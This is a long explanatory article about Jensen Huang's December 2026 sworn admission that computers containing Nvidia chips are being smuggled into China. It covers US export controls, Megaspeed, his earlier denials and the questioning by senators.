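# Jensen Huang's sworn admission that smuggled Nvidia chips have reached China

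## Why was Nvidia's chief executive testifying about chips in China?

Nvidia is the American company that designs the processors on which most artificial intelligence (AI) systems run. US export controls, which forbid sending certain goods to certain countries or users without a licence, are meant to keep its most powerful products out of China. Jensen Huang had been back in his job as Nvidia's chief executive for ten days when he testified under oath on 3 December 2026 before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees those controls. He said he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China anyway, but denied that the company had knowingly helped them.

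### From chip to end user

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first designed for video games but suit AI because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. Training a large model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its answers become useful, which can take thousands of chips weeks or months. Running the finished model for users takes more chips. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips belong to its Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell.

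Several companies usually stand between Nvidia and the person or organisation that finally uses a chip, known as the end user. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Server makers buy the chips and build them into servers, often eight to a machine. They sell the servers to data centres and cloud firms, and a cloud firm may rent the computing time to somebody else. Export controls depend on who the end user is and where, but Nvidia may have sold the chip to a company several steps earlier. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes Huang as placing the leak at "our customers' customers' customer". He also said that servers often sit in their boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before being set up, so a machine can reach its declared address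 and go unused there for some time.

A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet, without any hardware entering China. Until recently, the controls dealt with this remote access far less directly than with shipments.

### Why the United States restricts them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, gives mainly military reasons. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, the agency argues that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, or carry out cyber-espionage and disinformation campaigns. (The rule has "Super Intelligence" wherever most people would write "artificial intelligence", in line with a presidential order.)

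Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim more broadly, as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, including civilian ones. That fits the rules better, because they restrict even an online retailer such as Alibaba, which controls meant only to hinder the Chinese army could leave alone.

### The controls since 2022

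The controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. They applied to chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. BIS measures calculating speed by what it now calls total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The limit was 4,800, and Nvidia's A100 and H100 were above it. Nvidia responded by offering Chinese buyers the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

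On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which brought both of those chips under control, and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might travel. Nvidia then designed the H20. It scores only about 2,400, which makes it weak for training, but it has a lot of fast memory, so it is quite good at running finished models.

President Donald Trump's administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

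On 8 December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The H200 scores nearly 16,000, more than six times the H20's score.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into law in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse any application to send such chips to China. It now considers each application on its merits, provided that the chip is no more powerful than the H200 and its equivalents and was already on sale in the United States. The ceiling is a performance score of 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory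 in the United States must test the chips before they leave the country.

The easing covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that BIS still presumes refusal for the same chips shipped to China from any other country. An H200 from TSMC's factory in Taiwan therefore has to go through the United States, where the government collects its 25% as an import tariff.

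Some members of Congress have since objected to how BIS drew up and applied these conditions. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, sent him the proposed conditions in early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with US officials at Kessler's request. This account comes from a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), which is not a neutral source. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

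The Chinese government limited sales more than the American government did. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but the first deliveries did not arrive until August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing granted import licences case by case and that each buyer had to keep most of the chips Washington allowed it to buy outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, AsiaOne reported. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

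### What may go to China in December 2026

The most recent rule, in force since 19 November 2026, targets ways of getting around the controls. Anyone who knowingly supplies AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if that data centre provides Chinese companies with a significant volume of computing. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined score of 12,000,000, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that were already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems like those used by online shops and social media companies.

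The rule also requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted to a user or country other than the declared one. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS published the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

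| Transaction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 or weaker restricted chip, from the United States to China | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case. Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| The same chip, from a third country to China | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
| A stronger chip, such as Blackwell's B200, to China | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
| AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, except for buyers with a US parent |
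| AI chips to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing above the threshold | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case |

The top row is the least settled. Neither BIS's summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its changes includes a withdrawal of the H200 policy, so the legal route still appears to be open, though Nvidia isn't using it for now.

### The argument over selling to China

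Supporters of tight controls argue that because Chinese laboratories have less computing power than American ones, every chip kept from them helps preserve the US lead. At the hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, described a race to control machine intelligence that the country must not lose. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had never met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to have American AI technology. Both speeches are in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Congress is considering two bills that would tighten the controls.

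Huang has argued for years that the world, including China, should build its AI on American technology. He says that if Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will write their software for Chinese ones, and the American industry will lose revenue and its place as the standard. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Huang also lobbied for months for the H200 decision. Kessler defended it in similar terms when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the January rule, saying controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

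The dispute over selling chips to China depends largely on whether Chinese companies without Nvidia's chips would go short or buy Chinese ones, and events in 2026 weaken both sides' arguments. Beijing held back H200s that Washington had already approved, to reduce China's dependence on American technology. It will probably not let Nvidia become the national standard, whatever the United States permits. But if Chinese chips are good enough to fill the gap, American refusals achieve less than their supporters hope. The smuggling is some evidence that they are not yet good enough, since few people would take that risk for a product with a close substitute in China.

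### From the November reports to the hearing

This dispute was several years old when press reports in November 2026 linked it to a scandal. Jensen Huang acknowledged an extramarital affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia that US authorities are investigating over chip smuggling. US officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, though he has said he does not believe she is a spy.

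Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026), and Nvidia announced it the next day. Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. The company called the departure a resignation and gave no reason for it, but AP and NPR have both written that Huang was removed. News agencies put the fall in Nvidia's shares at the opening of trading at either 12% or 14%, and the shares had recovered much of that by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026).

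He was away for less than two weeks. On 23 November Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him. The directors said they were satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from "senior levels of the United States government", confident that his return posed no national security risk. The independence of that reassurance is open to question, because Trump has acknowledged that the falling stock market was part of why he backed Huang. Mollman and Feldman reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that Trump telephoned Huang twice during the absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board. A committee of independent directors is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang. The board has also set up a committee on national security and export controls, and is looking for a chief compliance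 officer.

Congress asked Huang to appear without waiting for those inquiries. He had 27 days to prepare for his House appearance, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). That would put the request at about 4 November, a week before he resigned. By the time he appeared, the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, as Bonifacic reported in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (2026).

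On 1 December, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned Huang under oath for more than 11 hours behind closed doors. This was a transcribed interview, in which a stenographer takes down every word. Teter was interviewed on 2 December. The House committee's summaries indicated that the two men had contradicted each other on several points, according to Wang in *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (2026). The committees' chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, released the full transcript of Huang's interview on 4 December (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

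The Senate hearing on 3 December was the first time Huang had faced public questioning before Congress since the scandal broke. He was the only witness listed in the notice for the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*, which lasted about three hours. Scott opened by citing reports that companies were evading the controls through smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access from places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He wanted to know "who knew what and when they knew it". Warren said the main questions were how Huang had, in her view, spent years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that", rather than his affair.

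## What exactly did Huang admit, and what had he said before?

Huang made the admission in answer to the hearing's first question. His opening statement had included the words "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and Scott said he hoped the past tense meant that Huang now had doubts. Scott then asked whether Huang believed that Megaspeed or someone else was smuggling chips. Huang replied, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (2026), an unofficial transcript in the newsletter Decoding Fox News.

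### What the sentence covers

Huang stated a belief and did not tell Scott what it was based on. He may have been relying on findings from Nvidia's own staff, or only on press reports that the senators had also read. He spoke of computers, which other companies build, rather than loose chips leaving Nvidia. He named no seller, quantity or chip model, and he did not mention China. That destination comes from Scott's question, though Huang did not dispute it and every news report took him to mean China.

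He still conceded that the smuggling is continuing, since "are being smuggled" is in the present tense. Smuggling is illegal, so he also accepted that someone is breaking US export law. And when Scott offered him "Megaspeed or someone else", he did not say it was someone else.

Some of the coverage overstated what Huang admitted. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath*, wrote after the House interview that Huang had admitted his own company smuggled the chips. Neither the House committee's summary nor the reports of the Senate hearing contain such an admission, and Huang denied it on both days. NPR, in an account published by MPR News as *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), claims in a heading that Nvidia's top chips went to China. That may well be true, but Huang did not say which chips were in the smuggled computers.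 They could have been Blackwells or H100s that were several years old.

The admission also covered only hardware. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers with links to China's military. Huang answered that the users of such services were "not my customers" and that knowing who they are is "a real problem for the world, for us", as Mollman and Feldman reported. He admitted that Nvidia cannot see who these users are, but not that anyone had broken a rule.

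### Where Huang put the leak

In the rest of his answer to Scott, Huang called the supply chain beyond Nvidia "complicated and vast" and said there are "sources of leakages" along it. Later in the hearing he placed the problem with "our customers' customers' customer". He also said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send chips to China, according to CBS News. On this account, the smuggling starts with companies that Nvidia does not deal with.

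How well that holds up depends on whom Nvidia counts as a customer. If it counts only server makers, Huang's "great confidence" doesn't cover the cloud firms they supply, such as Megaspeed, or anyone who buys or rents from those firms. But Nvidia has treated cloud firms as customers too. Huang testified that he met Alice Huang in late 2023 at a dinner for new cloud customers, according to ABC News' *Key takeaways from Jensen Huang's heated congressional hearing* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia barred Megaspeed from buying its chips by putting it on an internal no-sale list. If cloud firms count, Nvidia had lost confidence in at least one customer eighteen months before Huang's statement, though he may have meant only the customers it still has.

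### The written statement

Huang had nearly admitted the smuggling in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), before Scott questioned him. He wrote that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" because the problem is too complex. This implies that smuggling was happening, and "come to recognize" suggests that he used to think otherwise. He did not mention his earlier denials.

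In the same passage, Huang calls for industry and government to work in partnership, and he repeated the point to Scott, saying that Nvidia can comply fully with the law and chips will still leak out somewhere along the supply chain. He is probably right, since Nvidia cannot police a firm that buys a server third-hand. But it can refuse to sell, as it did with Megaspeed, and Huang says in his statement that the company has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. Even if no company can stop smuggling alone, it remains unclear how much of it Nvidia could have stopped.

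In his denial, Huang wrote that he believed the company had sold no restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This is a statement about what Huang believes Nvidia believed. To contradict it, an investigator would have to show that people at Nvidia had concluded that a customer was diverting chips and that the company sold to it anyway. The statement would still be true if staff had a suspicion and did not pursue it, received a warning and did not read it, or deliberately avoided asking.

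According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, Huang repeatedly said during the House interview that Teter, the general counsel, was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. If so, Huang's belief about the company's state of mind is weaker evidence, because it depends largely on what Teter and his staff told him.

The denial also applies only to restricted chips, which may not go to China without a US licence, not to the large legal trade in weaker chips. Warren's figure of nearly a million advanced chips sold to China, some to what she called Chinese military companies, does not separate restricted chips from weaker ones, so it neither supports nor refutes him.

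Huang had used the same formula two days earlier. The statement he prepared for House investigators contains it word for word, according to a Washington Sun report quoted in Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Doesn’t Believe Chips Were Diverted* (2026). (The headline is wrong. Huang had denied selling to known diverters, which is not the same as denying that anyone diverted chips.)

Huang comes closest to explaining his earlier denials in a passage of the written statement about his own career. He wrote that he had devoted himself to engineering and "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". He and the company now better understand the methods that China and others "might employ" to get restricted technology, he added. Several senators found this account hard to believe from the head of the world's largest chipmaker. It does give him a defence against the charge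 of lying, because if he did not understand the danger, he may have denied it sincerely. But it also requires him to plead ignorance of something newspapers had been reporting for years.

After the hearing, Nvidia said that Huang had "made clear NVIDIA's compliance with export control laws," Mollman and Feldman reported. The company also described its new safeguards, which include a new vice president of global intelligence and a chief security officer who will report directly to Huang.

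### Megaspeed: belief, proof and an open investigation

Several news organisations conflated Huang's comments on Megaspeed. In his written statement, Huang said that he "did not believe" the firm was diverting chips. This describes what he believed at some unspecified time in the past. It is not evidence of what Megaspeed did, and it does not include what he believes now.

He also said Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips, AP reported. Nvidia's search was incomplete, which weakens that finding. Huang testified that the company's inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at all the boxes. AP also reported him saying that he had not seen *evidence* against Megaspeed, a stronger claim than having no proof. A customer's reluctance to open boxes is some evidence, even if it has an innocent explanation, and Nvidia took it seriously enough to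 stop selling to the firm.

Nvidia is still investigating Megaspeed and affiliated companies, so it has not cleared any of them. Huang said Nvidia was learning about the affiliates "through media reports, just as you are". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to MPR News.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026), a news agency story about the written statement, merges these. It reported that Huang had claimed Megaspeed "was not diverting chips to China", and that he therefore seemed to contradict what he had told the House. Much of that contradiction disappears with the exact wording, because Huang could consistently believe that smugglers were at work and say that he had not believed Megaspeed was one of them.

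Huang's wording changed between his two prepared statements that week, which Bourg (2026) compared in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties*. On Tuesday, 1 December, he told the House that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". On Thursday he told the Senate that he "did not believe" it was diverting them. Bourg reads this as a retreat from a claim about what happened to a claim about what Huang thought. But Tuesday's version was already hedged, although the summary in Stanciuc (2026), *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, omitted the hedge. The change of tense seems to matter more, because by Thursday Huang was no longer vouching for Megaspeed, as he had cautiously done on Tuesday.

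The sentence may have changed because Teter gave his reportedly conflicting account on the day in between. Huang's lawyers may also have simply wanted safer wording after 11 hours of hostile questions. The denial about Megaspeed changed during the week, but the denial of knowingly selling to diverters stayed the same.

### The earlier denials

Huang and his company had maintained for years that Nvidia's most advanced chips were not reaching China illegally. His best-known denial dates from 2025, when he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority quotes the remark and notes that he was not under oath. Bloomberg reported that he had denied there was evidence of smuggling or of diversion from nearby markets into China, in a story reprinted as Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials*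 (2026). His denial therefore covered diversion through third countries, the route that most worried the senators in December.

Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion, which was a broader claim than he needed to make. It covered any evidence that journalists, customs officers and federal investigators might have had, and he was in no position to know what they had. A cautious executive would have said only that Nvidia had found no evidence.

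Huang had given two other assurances. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* reports that he once said he was certain China was not using American chips to train its weapons. He also said he had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, a remark that Warren quoted back to him at the hearing without giving a date. This last claim is the most specific, because whether Nvidia counted the chips is a matter of fact, while whether evidence of smuggling exists somewhere in the world is open to argument.

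In June 2026, Huang declined the Senate Banking Committee's invitation to testify at its June 11 hearing on AI. Warren responded that "the American people deserve answers in a public forum", according to the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026). The hearing was about AI in general, so his refusal isn't evidence that he was avoiding the subject of smuggling in particular. As a result of his refusal, the committee waited another six months to question him.

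### What he told the House on 1 December

Huang first softened his position in private. According to the House committee's summary, he said that he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny it, and he called it a "complex problem". When members repeatedly asked whether he stood by his earlier remarks, he would not answer and referred them to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures.

The Democrat Greg Meeks, who took part in the questioning, went further, saying in remarks that Bloomberg quoted that Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". This is a stronger claim than saying Huang did not deny it, since a witness can decline to deny a report without having a view of it. Both versions are politicians' paraphrases, and the Republican one appears under the heading "Jensen Finally Admits AI Chip Diversion Exists", so neither reliably shows how far Huang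 went that day. Two days later, Huang removed most of the doubt by telling Scott in his own words what he believed.

Meeks added that this "was not the case when he made prior statements". He most likely meant that Huang had not accepted the fact before. The words could also mean that no chips had yet been diverted when Huang issued his denials, which would make the denials true. That reading does not fit well with the dates, because US officials had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024.

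For much of Tuesday Huang said that he did not know or could not recall. According to the committee's summary, he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue it earned from them, what checks it had made on the firm or why it had stopped selling to it. He did remember thinking that Megaspeed had "good operations". On Thursday he told the senators that the sales had stopped because Megaspeed had resisted some inspections and Teter had then put it on the no-sale list. Huang may simply have asked his staff in the two days between, but he had already had almost four weeks to prepare for Tuesday, and why Nvidia had dropped a customer at the centre of a federal investigation was an obvious question.

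His answers on China's interest in his products differ in a similar way. According to the summary, he said on Tuesday that he was not aware that Chinese intelligence was interested in Nvidia's technology. In Thursday's written statement, he said he "of course" knew that China wanted the most sophisticated AI chips. Both statements could be true if he knew that China wanted the chips but not that its intelligence services did, though that seems unlikely.

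### Did he lie?

Warren has made two accusations against Huang that require different evidence. In her opening statement, published as YubaNet's *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026), she accused him of lying to the public, to investors and "perhaps" to regulators. She said he did this by "swearing there was no evidence" of smuggling after the New York Times had already put the story on its front page. Huang's 2025 remark was not made under oath, so "swearing" is a figure of speech.

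After the hearing, Warren said that Huang had "demonstrably lied to Congress" and that she would begin asking other committee members to support a referral to the Justice Department, according to Inquisitr's *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury* (2026). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said there was a "good chance" that Huang had lied and spoke of "inconsistencies" (Parks, *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*, 2026). Perjury concerns sworn testimony, so a false remark to the press in 2025 would not qualify.

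In his 2025 denial, Huang said that no evidence existed, but there was some. Besides the newspaper reports, he knew of a US government investigation into Megaspeed, which he told the Republican senator Mike Rounds he had learned about in 2024. An investigation can end with nothing found, but this one was still a good reason to say that the matter was under investigation, or to say nothing. Huang could reply to Warren that he had no proof at the time, and by his own account Nvidia still has none against Megaspeed. That would not justify the denial, because evidence can make a claim more likely without proving it.

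Some of Huang's testimony helps him. He told Warren that he did not recall anyone in the federal government ever questioning him about smuggling. He could have known about an investigation without knowing what evidence the investigators had. If nobody had shown him any, he might have meant that Nvidia itself had seen no evidence and put it carelessly.

His dates are harder to accept. Rounds asked when he became aware that smuggling was possible, and Huang said he was guessing but put it at "around 2025 timeframe". But if NPR's description of what he knew is right, he had known since 2024 of an inquiry into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. It is hard to see how he could have known that and remained unaware for months that diversion was possible. He could have heard that Megaspeed was in trouble without hearing why, but he would need to say so.

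The timing of Huang's denial also matters. The House committee dates it only to 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June of that year. If Huang spoke after that, he denied there was any evidence of diversion when his own company had already dropped a customer for obstructing its inspections. The case against him is weaker if he spoke earlier, because it then rests on the press reports and the federal inquiry.

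The claim to have counted Megaspeed's chips may prove the most awkward for Huang. It could be true of an earlier visit, but not of the period after Megaspeed began keeping inspectors away from some of the boxes. Warren replied that the chips are now reportedly turning up in a data centre project in Shanghai. This does not show that the count was false, because somebody can move a server the day after an inspector counts it, but if the reports are correct, a count was never much reason for reassurance.

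According to the House summary, Huang said he was not aware that China's military used Nvidia's chips. If that is true, his assurances about this were reckless, given how little he knew, but they were not lies.

The sworn statements would be harder to prove false than the public ones. "To the best of my knowledge" and "I did not believe" describe what Huang believed, so Megaspeed's guilt alone would not make either untrue. An accuser would need to show that somebody had told him otherwise.

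On the evidence so far, the 2025 denial was false as Huang worded it, and he had reason to know that, though it is unproven that he did. The best evidence would be what Nvidia's compliance staff told him about Megaspeed before he spoke. Scott said at the start of the hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records and correspondence on the matter.

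## How did senators press him, and how did he answer?

Scott gave each senator six minutes with Huang instead of the usual five, and asked Huang to be as quick "as humanly possible". That left little time for follow-up questions. Some senators also put several claims into one question, so Huang could reply to whichever suited him. Not all the senators were hostile. Decoding Fox News, which published edited transcripts of the hearing hour by hour, left out those who let Huang talk at length. It says that Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, spent half his time praising Huang and hardly let him speak.

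### Scott's choice

In his opening statement, Scott treated the affair and the chips as separate matters. He said Huang's moral failings were his own, but whether he had jeopardised national security was a matter for the Senate. He supposed that Huang had "an army of lawyers" and advised him to rely on the truth. According to Hendrix, Scott said that if anyone had put national security at risk, knowingly or not, Huang could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew".

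The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) summarises this as a warning of a possible "cover-up". It also offered Huang a chance to help repair the harm if he had caused it unknowingly. Huang seemed to accept that offer in his first answer, when he conceded that chips had been smuggled and called for a partnership with the government. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that he also promised to share information about possible diversion.

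It is less clear what that partnership would involve. Three Republican senators, McCormick, Banks and Ricketts, have written export-control bills that Scott wants in the annual defence bill. Scott told Huang he hoped for his "full throated" support for such legislation, then moved on without waiting for a reply. Minutes earlier, Warren had said that Huang "lobbied hard" to remove similar provisions from the previous year's defence bill and had succeeded. Asking Huang directly whether he would now support them would have been a good test of his change of mind, but Scott did not do so.

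### Profit before security

Warren argued that Huang had sold chips to China for profit and lied to justify it. In her questioning, she challenged his past statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. "It was not a lie," Huang replied, in Mollman's account. "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." Newsweek used an AI assistant to produce Mollman's story, but other reports support it. CBS News also reports that he said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, and *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I made statements that were truthful."

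Warren had asked about diversion to China in general, which Huang had just conceded was happening, but he defended himself on only one company. In his written statement he had retreated from defending that company, leaving open whether he still believed it was innocent. Under Warren's questioning that morning, he said he did.

Warren also asked whether Nvidia's applications for export licences had accurately described the risk of Chinese military access. Huang said the company had argued that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That doesn't settle the matter, because an army can use a chip without depending on it. China's armed forces might avoid building a weapons programme around a supplier that Washington could cut off, but still want a few thousand smuggled processors for research. Nvidia's statements in those applications matter more than Huang's remarks to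 reporters, because officials would have relied on the applications when deciding whether to allow a sale.

Some Republicans distrusted Huang's motives well before the scandal. John Kennedy of Louisiana, a member of the committee, skipped Huang's meeting with Republican senators in December 2025. He told reporters he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on selling chips to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*. "He's got more money than the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost," Kennedy said, "and he wants even more." Warren, whose party was excluded from the meeting, accused Huang of lobbying Republicans in secret.

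Huang's financial interest is a reason to discount his policy advice. It does not show that he tolerated smuggling, but it makes the suspicion reasonable. Nvidia is paid when it sells a chip to a server maker, and it earns the same amount whether the server stays in Malaysia or ends up in Shanghai. It would lose sales if it checked closely where its chips go.

Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said American companies were asking for more chips than they could get, and Huang had testified that morning that they should come first. He asked why Nvidia had instead sold to Megaspeed, which he called an obscure offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. Huang answered that America is a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it. That is a fair reason to have foreign customers, but it does not explain why Megaspeed got so many chips during a shortage.

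### Had Nvidia counted every chip?

Van Hollen got further by asking about Huang's claim to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips. He dated the remark to October 2026, sixteen months after Nvidia had dropped Megaspeed over boxes that the firm seemed unwilling to show inspectors. That timing makes the claim harder to defend, because Nvidia already had reason to doubt that it had seen everything.

Van Hollen asked whether Huang was testifying that neither Megaspeed nor any affiliate had transferred chips, including Blackwells, to China. Huang said Nvidia checked by visiting data centres and comparing the equipment there with what it had shipped. "We have found no evidence that the claims were substantiated," he said.

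This kind of comparison can work well if inspectors have access to everything and know every site. The boxes cast doubt on whether they had that access. Nvidia did not know every site either, as Huang's answer to Van Hollen's next question showed. "We don't know all of them today," he said of the affiliates. He also said Nvidia would work with law enforcement to look into the reports of Blackwells in China, and had no conclusions yet.

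Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked how Nvidia kept affiliates of restricted customers from getting its technology. Huang repeated that Nvidia was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed, according to Mollman and Feldman. His belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips can therefore apply only to Megaspeed itself, and it could be correct even if chips reached China through a sister company that Nvidia had never heard of.

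### Who rents the chips?

Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, where counting the hardware could not show who was using it. Huang agreed that identifying the users was "precisely one of the challenges".

Mollman and Feldman interpret the reply as being about chips that pass through intermediaries, which is a different problem from remote access. A smuggled server has left its declared address, so an inspector can find that it is missing. With remote access, the server stays at that address, and even a perfect inspection would find nothing wrong. Only the cloud firm's customer records would show who was using it, and a customer can hide behind a shell company.

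Huang was probably right that Nvidia can't see these users directly. But Nvidia could require cloud firms to check their customers' identities as a condition of sale, and his answer did not address that. The November rule on remote access makes the omission more serious, because it gives suppliers a legal reason to ask who the renters are. The rule covers only those who knowingly supply such data centres, though, so a supplier could also benefit from not asking, unless BIS treats obvious warning signs as knowledge.

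### Why sell older chips to China?

Britt mainly challenged Huang over legal sales. She asked why he still supported selling some of Nvidia's chips to Beijing when he had acknowledged that it was a threat to national security. He said older generations of American technology should be allowed to compete abroad if the US government permitted the sales. Britt called this "totally unacceptable". She suggested that arrogance explained his mistakes better than naivety, and Huang replied that he was taking steps to address the concerns.

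The H200 is an older chip, but it scores more than three times the limit Washington set in 2022. If Nvidia keeps releasing faster chips, a policy of selling China the previous generation will allow more powerful hardware into the country every few years. Huang did not say at what level of performance he would stop the sales.

His condition about government permission is also less modest than it sounds, because Nvidia had lobbied for the H200 policy and had a say in its terms.

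A better argument for Huang's position is that a Chinese company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for one. The US government also learns something about the buyer through the conditions attached to a licensed sale. However, legal H200 sales would not reduce demand for Blackwells, and the argument has hardly been tested because Beijing has kept most of the approved H200s out of mainland China.

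### The affair and the board

Most questions about Alice Huang concerned his private life, but some were about how Nvidia treated her company. Van Hollen cited a report by The Information that she had told colleagues and customers she could always get Nvidia's chips because of her close relationships there. Jensen Huang called this boasting and "just not true", and said he believed they were not yet having an affair when she said it. He said his business team had managed the account "the entire time".

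Huang said the affair ran from late 2024 to late 2025 or early 2026. If that is accurate, it cannot explain Megaspeed's rapid growth in 2023, though it did overlap with the last months of Nvidia's sales to the firm. The affair also continued after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June 2025, which is a point in Huang's favour because the relationship evidently did not protect Megaspeed. But he is a poor witness to how his team handled the account, since two days earlier he could not tell the House how much Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks Nvidia had made.

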